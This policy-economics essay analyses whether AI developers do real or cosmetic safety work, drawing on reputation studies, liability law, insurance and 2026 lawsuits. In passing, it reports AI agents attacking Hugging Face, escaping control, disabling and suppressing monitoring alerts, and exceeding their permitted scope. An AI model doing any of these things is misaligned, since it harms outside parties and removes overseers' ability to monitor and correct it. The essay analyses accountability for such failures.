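Outside testing works best against specific claims about models that outsiders can use.

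| Company's claim | What an outside team can do |
|---|---|
| The public model refuses 99% of the requests in a named test | Repeat the test, then try new requests of the same kind |
| The new model breaks its limits less often than the old one | Compare both in several settings, if the old one is still available |
| The company monitors all internal use of its models | Very little without logs |
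| A safety committee can stop a release | Very little without decision records and interviews |
| Safety comes first at the company | Nothing, because no test result would contradict it |

Outside testers could expose a company doing cosmetic work if it makes either of the first two claims, but not if it makes the others. The third claim covers some of the most serious risks. No outside team could have tested the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's permission.

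This gives a company a reason to replace numbers with vague promises. In the earlier example, where a team made 100 runs and acted on four failures, a company earns $162 million if it does real work and publishes a checkable figure, but loses $73 million if it does cosmetic work and publishes a false one. If it could get the same $300 million of credit by promising to take safety seriously, it would earn $280 million from cosmetic work with no risk of a failed repetition. Real work would be more profitable only if the vague promise brought in less than $182 million of credit, about 60% of the credit for a checkable claim.

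Customers and investors could ignore safety claims that come without a test description. A regulator could go further and require every developer to publish its results on the same set of tests, including any poor results. Developers would still prepare for those tests, so the set would need some unpublished questions and regular changes. But a company could no longer avoid contradiction by withholding specific results.

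## Who makes a company pay once cosmetic safety work is exposed?

An adverse finding costs a company money only if somebody reacts to it. In the running example, the loss from exposure, L, is $1 billion. With careful checkers (qC = 0.3, qR = 0.1), L has to exceed $500 million for real safety work to be more profitable than cosmetic work. Nobody has measured L for an AI developer, but economists have measured similar losses in other industries and found that they depend heavily on whom the company harmed.

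### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Researchers usually estimate a company's reputational loss from its share price. They estimate how the shares normally move with the market and treat any further movement around an announcement as investors' response to the news. They then subtract the fine and compensation the company has to pay. The remainder is the profit investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms.

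In the United States this is hard to measure, because news of an investigation, a penalty and the lawsuits that follow can come out over several years. It was easier to measure in Britain until about 2011, because the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and shareholders almost never sued afterwards. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements made between 2001 and January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands or other news came out at the same time, which left 40.

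Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% after adjusting for overall market movements. In the 26 cases where a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling a financial product, the average fall was 2.62%. In the other 14 cases, the company had wronged outsiders, for example by failing to check for money laundering or by trading to move a market price. Shares in these companies rose by an average of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

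Excluding the payments, the reputational loss was 2.31% of a company's value in the first group, and the second group had no measurable loss. Armour and colleagues describe the reputational losses as nearly nine times the fines. Based on their averages for the 26 cases, the losses were about seven times the fines and compensation combined.

The size of the fines can't explain the difference, since companies that harmed outsiders paid slightly more on average (0.19% of their value, against 0.13%). Armour and colleagues also checked whether investors were just writing off the profits from a forbidden practice, but the loss was no larger where the practice had clearly been profitable. Still, 40 cases is a small sample, and 29 of the companies were financial firms. Poor money-laundering checks are also very different from a disaster with identifiable victims.

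Pollution is a better comparison in that respect, because the harm to outsiders is easier to see. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws, but the loss was about the same size as the legal penalties. A summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the 2005 result and found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in newer data either.

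Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that between 1980 and 2009, shares in American companies fell significantly on news of environmentally irresponsible conduct. But shares can also fall because investors expect fines and clean-up costs, so her finding doesn't show that customers or suppliers cared.

Companies that mislead investors fare much worse. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties.

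### Why this matters for AI

The gravest harms from AI would fall mostly on people who have never bought anything from the developer, such as the victims of a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help. If an adverse finding cost a $50 billion developer 2.31% of its value, the loss L would be about $1.16 billion, and real safety work would earn $131 million more than cosmetic work. If the finding concerned only harm to outsiders and cost the developer only a $1 million fine, cosmetic work would earn about $100 million more than real work.

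The percentages may not carry over to the largest developers, because Armour and colleagues found that larger companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic is expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion.

A developer can also do real work on risks to its customers and cosmetic work on risks to outsiders. Suppose real work costs $50 million more than cosmetic work for each kind of risk and lowers the chance of an adverse finding by 20 percentage points. If an adverse finding costs the developer $1 billion when it concerns customers and $100 million when it concerns outsiders, real work leaves the developer $150 million better off on customer risks and $30 million worse off on outsider risks. The developer then has a financial reason to protect its customers' data properly but do only cosmetic work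 on risks such as pandemics.

Outsiders can ask for compensation, but they have little to bargain with. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on July 27 that Hugging Face wanted the compute and full records of what OpenAI's agents had done during their attack. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand. Even if every exposed developer could expect a $100 million bill, cosmetic work would still be $80 million ahead in the running example. Hugging Face is also a well-known company that can press its case in public, which most victims could not do.

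However, a developer makes its safety claims to the people it trades with, so a false claim wrongs them even when the danger is to somebody else. Armour and colleagues counted misleading advertisements as wrongs against customers and late announcements as wrongs against investors. If a developer had lied to its customers about its tests for biological weapons, the case would partly resemble the 26 that investors punished. But customers misled about a pandemic safeguard would still have a product that works, whereas those who buy a misleading financial product lose money. The developer's loss would probably be smaller than in the financial cases, and smaller again if its claim was true but selective.

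### Does a good record help or hurt?

A later test gives some support to Godfrey's theory that good works protect a company like insurance. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2008) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Projects aimed at society at large gave shareholders some protection when the bad news came, but projects aimed at a company's trading partners gave none.

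Safety work on risks to outsiders resembles the protective kind. If the British results also apply to AI, developers would earn the most useful credit for work on the risks that would hurt them least, so they would be especially tempted to do cosmetic work on those risks.

A strong record of social responsibility can also make a company's shares fall further when fraud is exposed. Bartov, Marra and Momente (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and the market reaction to negative events*, studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, whether because of an honest error or fraud. Todesco, in *CSR Destroys Value When Firms Stop Leading by Example*, gives figures for 560 restatements between 2005 and 2016, 461 for honest errors and 99 for fraud. After an honest error, shares in companies with strong records fell by 1.4%, compared with 2.1% for companies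 with weak records. After a fraud, shares in companies with strong records fell by 4.2%, compared with 2% for those with weak records.

On these figures, a good record reduces a company's average loss as long as fewer than about 24% of its restatements reveal fraud. The share in the whole sample was 18%, which is why studies that mix fraudulent and non-fraudulent restatements find that goodwill protects companies. *CSR and market reactions to adverse events* (Marra, 2023) describes the same pattern in a larger sample of 1,165 restatements, 143 of them fraudulent.

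The two sets of findings are probably compatible, because a good record helps a company only while people are unsure whether it meant to do wrong, and proof of fraud removes that doubt.

If people reacted to AI safety failures in the same way, the loss would depend on what they believed about the company's intentions. Suppose L is $1 billion for a company with a weak record. Scaling L by the restatement figures gives a company with a good record a loss of $667 million if it seems to have made an honest mistake and $2.1 billion if it seems to have deceived people.

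| How people interpret adverse findings | Cosmetic payoff | Real payoff | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as honest mistakes | $80m | $113m | Real work |
| All as deception | −$350m | −$30m | Silence |
| Correctly in each case | −$350m | $113m | Real work |

A penalty that falls mainly on deception, unlike a higher L for everyone, need not drive careful developers into silence. Real work stays more profitable than silence as long as people mistake fewer than 79% of false alarms for deception. An inquiry into what the safety team knew can therefore be more effective than a larger fine, because it helps the public decide which loss to impose.

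Accounting fraud wrongs investors, though, so these results can't show how much investors would punish hypocrisy about harm to other people. Marra attributes the extra fall to the loss of a "reputational premium", the part of the share price that came from trust. In the running example, credit for safety is worth $300 million a year. If a developer lost only that credit, it would have to go without it for 20 months before L reached $500 million. A company that expected customers to forget within a year could still prefer cosmetic work.

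### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's customers did not visibly punish it for the attack in July 2026. Before the attack, the company had missed an internal revenue target for the first quarter and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. By mid-August OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users and more than two million business customers. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI добилась удвоения выручки с начала года*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that annualised revenue in July was more than 20% higher than in June.

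This is weak evidence that the attack cost OpenAI nothing. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20, so most of July's sales came before customers could have reacted. Demand for its agents was also rising sharply because of a new product, ChatGPT Work, so revenue might have grown faster without the attack.

There is also no similar company to compare it with. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on July 30, and its growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again, and the slowdown may have had nothing to do with safety.

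Other costs, such as revenue lost to delays, are easier to see. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. Such delays can also be part of real safety work, so only some of the lost revenue counts as punishment for the earlier failure.

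The cause of the political response is also hard to identify. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, but Axios reports that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

There is less evidence about how staff respond. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so he gave up something valuable. But one resignation can't show how staff in general respond to a safety failure, especially a failure at a rival company.

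### Procurement rules

Harming outsiders becomes expensive for a developer when someone it depends on has committed in advance to respond. A large customer can write that commitment into its purchasing rules. Governments are the obvious candidates because they buy AI and are accountable to the people an accident would hurt.

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year from public contracts and would be suspended from them for two years if an independent body confirmed that its safety claims rested on cosmetic work. If an adverse finding would otherwise cost $100 million, the suspension raises the total loss, L, to $900 million. Real safety work would then earn $80 million more than cosmetic work, instead of $80 million less. A five-year suspension would raise L to $2.1 billion. At that level, a careful developer might stop making safety claims, unless the government also refused to buy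 from companies that made none.

A buyer with that much power can also use it in disputes unrelated to hollow safety claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic names the Pentagon among the risks it describes to investors. A rule that relies on an independent body's findings would give officials less room to punish a supplier they merely dislike.

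### Disclosure before a stock listing

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must tell investors about the risks to its business. Anthropic filed the required document, called an S-1, on October 26, 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm Anthropic's brand, business and results.

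Such a document puts safety claims in front of investors. A developer that describes a safeguard in its S-1 and doesn't operate it has misled investors, whose reaction costs a company the most, on the evidence above. Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News. A broad warning that safeguards might fail is much less useful than a description of a specific safeguard, because it is true of careful and careless developers alike. It may even protect a careless developer, which can later say that it warned investors.

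Investors may also dislike real safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic resembles the electric utilities that understated their emission cuts.

Anthropic warns in the filing that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A loss that hits every developer equally doesn't change the payoff gap, but it gives each of them a reason to want its rivals checked.

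Once a developer's shares trade publicly, researchers will be able to measure how investors respond to adverse findings about it. But investors' power over its managers may stay limited. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Other shareholders could sell after an adverse finding, but they would struggle to replace the people responsible.

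### Insurance terms

An insurer that covers harm to outsiders can charge a developer for the risk before anything goes wrong. In the earlier illustration, the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% with real safety work and 3% with cosmetic work. To cover $2 billion of damage, the insurer would have to charge at least $20 million a year in the first case and $60 million in the second. The $40 million difference would offset less than half of the extra cost of real work.

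Even that depends on the insurer knowing whether a developer's safety work is real or cosmetic. If it can't tell, it will charge both developers the same premium. It could instead require inside access for its own inspectors as a condition of cover. The insurer would then be acting as another auditor, but one that loses money when it passes a careless client.

### Recruitment

Staff may be the most promising source of financial pressure, because they trade with the company and some of them care a great deal about people who have no dealings with it. Anthropic lists trouble retaining key staff among its risks. Suppose each senior researcher who leaves after an adverse finding costs a developer $6 million in replacement and lost work, and the finding costs $100 million in other ways. At least 67 researchers would have to leave before L reached $500 million. Fewer departures could produce the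 same loss if the developer also had to pay more to everyone it hired afterwards.

Unvested shares discourage staff from leaving, especially when a stock listing is close. The researchers most likely to leave over cosmetic safety work are also the most likely to have been doing real safety work. Their departure hurts the company, but it may also weaken the safety work that remains. Job applicants can hurt the company in a similar way by turning down offers, without weakening its existing safety work, if they learn before signing that some of that work is cosmetic.

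## When does legal liability change the calculation?

A court can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders even if its customers and investors don't care about that harm. Liability for harm raises D, the part of the damage from an accident that the developer bears. Liability for misleading safety claims raises L, because it adds fines, damages and forced changes to any losses in the market. A developer can avoid liability for misleading claims by making no safety claims, but it can still be liable for harm.

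### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 2% with cosmetic safety work and 1% with real safety work, and an accident does $20 billion of harm. If the developer pays in full, it will pay an average of $400 million a year with cosmetic work and $200 million with real work. Real work costs an extra $100 million in the running example, so it is $100 million more profitable even if nobody checks the developer's claims.

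A developer that does no safety work and makes no claims is still liable for an accident. If its chance of an accident is also 2%, it loses $400 million on average. A developer that does real safety work loses $20 million on average, counting $300 million of credit for safety but not the profits from the rest of its business. Unlike a larger exposure loss, a larger D never leads a careful developer to stop making safety claims.

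Strict liability also means the court doesn't have to judge the safety work. Victims still have to prove that the developer's system caused the harm, which could be difficult if, for example, a criminal used several companies' models to design a pathogen. If victims could trace only half of accidents to the developer, strict liability would add $100 million to the payoff gap, just enough to cover the extra cost of real work. American courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, but whether they would apply it to AI development is unsettled.

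Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that American courts often look to an industry's customs and standards, so even voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, can carry legal weight. But courts don't accept a custom that is itself unreasonable. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals are equally careless.

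The effect of a negligence rule depends on how well courts recognise real safety work.

| Rule | Average yearly bill, cosmetic work | Average yearly bill, real work | Added to payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400m | $200m | $200m |
| Negligence, courts never mistaken | $400m | $0 | $400m |
| Negligence, courts blame 80% of cosmetic developers and 10% of real ones | $320m | $20m | $300m |
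| Negligence, courts blame 20% of both | $80m | $40m | $40m |

If courts are accurate, negligence works better than strict liability because a careful developer owes no damages. But a court may judge care by the precautions it can see, such as policies, committees and test reports, which cosmetic work also produces. In the last row, a developer with no safety programme would presumably lose every case and pay $400 million. Spending $20 million on cosmetic work cuts those damages to $80 million, so the negligence rule adds a $320 million incentive for cosmetic work to the reputation the developer gains from it. If courts wrongly blame 10% of careful developers, negligence works better than strict liability only if they also blame more than 55% of cosmetic ones.

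Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance and that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A court that looked only at the formal procedures might have found little wrong.

Strict liability also removes one advantage of not investigating a safeguard. A developer can lose a negligence case because of a memo describing a fault it knew about, but it pays the same under strict liability whether or not it knew.

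### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

A developer cannot pay more than it has. If it can pay only $5 billion of the $20 billion, its average bill under strict liability is $100 million with cosmetic work and $50 million with real work. Real work therefore reduces the average bill by $50 million but costs $100 million more to do, so cosmetic work is $50 million more profitable. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, the title of a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

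With these accident chances, strict liability alone would make real safety work the better choice only if the developer could pay at least $10 billion. Under an accurate negligence rule, $5 billion would be enough, because a careful developer pays no damages.

The problem is worst for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $20 billion to $10 billion would greatly benefit the public, but not a developer with $5 billion, which would lose everything in either case. The most valuable developers could probably raise $20 billion in ordinary times, but a disaster could destroy much of their value just when they needed to pay, and a severe pandemic could cost trillions.

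Legislators sometimes limit liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get compensation quickly but does nothing to limit the harm. They think a similar cap, combined with certification by a federal body, could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. In the example, a cap below $10 billion would leave cosmetic work more profitable than real work under strict liability, unless the certifier could tell the two apart.

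### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover damages that the developer can't pay itself. If a developer had to insure against the full $20 billion, an insurer that could recognise real safety work would need to charge at least $400 million a year for cosmetic work and $200 million for real work, so the developer would again face the full $200 million difference. Insurance would have to be compulsory, because an uninsured developer with $5 billion that does cosmetic work expects to lose only $100 million a year and would not volunteer to pay a $400 million premium.

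LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory insurance as an alternative to licensed private verifiers. These verifiers would certify developers, much as California's SB 813 proposed. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Their certificates would help a developer in court but would not fully shield it from liability. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, whereas an insurer risks its own money if its assessment is wrong.

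Cosmetic developers could have a strong incentive to find a lenient verifier. A certificate would save a cosmetic developer with $5 billion about $60 million a year if it cut the developer's chance of losing a negligence case from 80% to 20%.

Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that private specialists understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition keeps their standards current. Insurers may lack that expertise too, but they could hire the same specialists.

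Insurance can also weaken the incentive that liability creates. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium because it can't judge their safety work, a fully insured developer saves nothing by avoiding accidents. The insurance would then remove even the $50 million that liability had added to the payoff gap.

An insurer may also take a long time to learn that its prices are too low. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time it could win business from stricter rivals. An insurer with too little capital would itself be judgment-proof when the claim came.

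Finally, insurers may not offer enough cover. Suppose they would sell at most $2 billion, and the developer paid the next $5 billion itself. Even with accurate premiums, liability would add only $70 million to the payoff gap, less than the extra cost of real work.

### Fines for breaking safety promises

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding. According to the clause Kodama and Chen quote, a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, making prohibited false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or failing to publish or submit a required document.

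With the usual exposure probability of 0.3 and false-alarm probability of 0.1, one maximum fine adds (0.3 − 0.1) × $1 million, or $0.2 million, to the payoff gap. Each adverse finding would have to bring 500 maximum fines to cover the $100 million extra cost of real work. Even if a court treated every day of a year-long breach as a separate violation, there would be only 365 fines. A developer is large under the law only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

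The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to deliberate or negligent breaches, including refusing to supply documents or give the Commission access to a model. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. A fine of that size would add $120 million to the payoff gap, slightly more than the extra cost of real work. But actual fines could be lower, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026.

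### Deception and securities law

Laws against deception can apply to statements that are true but mislead by leaving out something important, so they may cover selective safety claims as well as false ones.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. On September 30, 2026, a senior official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, among others. On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of November 4, the FTC had not announced formal action against either company.

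Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC's demands cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials. This combination is useful for detecting cosmetic safety work because investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson seems unlikely to accept a developer's argument that a rogue agent caused the harm. He has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products and says he avoids "anthropomorphizing" the tools, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

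The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek fines from a company that breaks an earlier order. The inquiry could still be expensive. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Securities law adds another liability once a developer sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is generally liable to investors for a materially misleading registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. For most later statements, investors have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A specific but wrong description of a safeguard is therefore riskier in the registration statement than in a later blog post. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which gives a company a reason to avoid specifics in both.

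### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on October 14, alleging that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. The article notes that the allegations do not establish liability. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for young users and will keep improving them.

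A court order could cost OpenAI more than a fine would. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states also want to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, equal to 18,000 maximum fines under SB 53. With the usual probabilities, a loss of that size would add $3.6 billion to the payoff gap between real and cosmetic work. But a careful developer would make safety claims only if its chance of a false alarm were below 1%, so penalties on this scale require very accurate courts.

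California's lawsuit of November 16 comes closest to an accusation of cosmetic safety work. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

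The state relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Nuisance law matters here because it can protect the public at large, including people who never bought anything from OpenAI and whose harm might cost the company little revenue.

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published.

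Making a company give up its profits deters little if a court takes only what the company saved. In the running example, cosmetic work saves $100 million. If the company has to return that sum 30% of the time, it loses $30 million on average and remains $70 million ahead. To make cosmetic work unprofitable, the court would have to take more than $333 million each time it orders repayment. California might seek much more than the savings on safety work, for instance by claiming the profits from a model that OpenAI released sooner than it otherwise could have.

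### Court-ordered disclosure as verification

Even a lawsuit that ends without a large penalty can raise the exposure probability. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Government investigators can often demand documents by subpoena before they sue. Unlike auditors invited by developers, these investigators don't depend on the company for access, so it can't end their work by withdrawing.

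Internal messages may show why a manager rejected a safety test, and people often write them before they have reason to expect a lawsuit.

California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That month, OpenAI had published six new reports of misbehaviour with its disclosure framework. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two numbers may cover different kinds of event, but the inquiry produced a total that the public had not seen.

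California did not get everything it wanted from the subpoena. The state complains that OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the lawsuit goes ahead, a judge can decide which documents OpenAI must hand over.

To illustrate how much disclosure could add, suppose 30% of developers doing cosmetic work and 15% of those doing real work face a lawsuit that reaches this stage. The documents reveal cosmetic work 90% of the time, but stray messages make real work look hollow 5% of the time. The probability of exposure is then 0.27 for cosmetic work, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.0075 for real work. With L at $1 billion, real work earns $162.5 million more than cosmetic work.

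That result requires the documents to become public. Judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and companies can settle before a trial. If four in five cases ended without public disclosure, cosmetic work would be $47.5 million more profitable, excluding settlement costs. A government plaintiff can help by insisting that a settlement include a public account of what the government found.

### Does liability make companies less open?

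The main objection to liability is that it gives companies reasons to promise, record and report less. SB 53 may encourage vague promises even though its fines are small. An average loss of $0.2 million won't persuade a company to spend another $100 million on safety, but it is enough reason to delete a sentence committing it to a particular test.

When the law sets minimum content for a safety framework, a company gains less from vague drafting because it can't avoid the minimum by promising less. SB 53 requires a framework to cover topics such as risk assessment and the security of model weights, but lets developers make many of the commitments themselves. New York's RAISE Act requires more detail, and the EU's Code of Practice is sometimes more specific still. As Kodama and Chen explain, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before a release. A signatory's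 security plan must also cover insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's control.

Records can help or hurt a company in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and found that good governance records can lower liability and make insurance easier to obtain. A developer with something to hide may expect thorough records to increase its liability instead.

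Suppose the developers that can pay $5 billion face a negligence rule, and full records reduce the chance that a court blames a careful developer from 40% to 10% but raise the chance for a cosmetic one from 50% to 80%. Keeping records then saves the careful developer $15 million a year and costs the cosmetic developer $30 million, so only the careful developer would choose to keep them.

A court could remove the incentive to avoid keeping records by presuming negligence when required records are missing. A cosmetic developer without records would then pay an average of $100 million instead of $50 million, which is more than the $80 million it would pay with them. The proposed EU AI Liability Directive contained a similar presumption against defendants who disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, but the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Such a presumption needs a clear list of the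 records a company must keep, or courts will penalize companies for honest gaps. The Code already requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years.

Reporting an incident can also help a company's opponents. According to the Associated Press, California cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is unwise. Criminal inquiries add to the pressure on individuals. Arizona has opened one into OpenAI and other AI companies over suspected intrusions into banks, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper citing Reuters.

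Legal pressure has not completely silenced OpenAI so far. The company published its disclosure framework in September, after Florida sued and while California was investigating. Public anger over the Hugging Face attack may have outweighed the pressure from lawsuits to stay secretive.

Limited immunity would make reporting less risky, much as confidentiality does. If plaintiffs couldn't use a report as evidence, filing it would cost a company little beyond staff time, and even California's small fine could make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it.

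Victims should still be able to use the underlying logs, messages and testimony. The immunity should lapse if the report is late or knowingly false, or if the company doesn't fix the fault.

Evaluators may need similar protection. Because the FTC's inquiry includes METR, developers might worry that whatever they show an evaluator will reach an enforcement agency. Shielding an evaluator's notes would make developers more willing to open their records, but investigators should still be able to demand those records from the developer.
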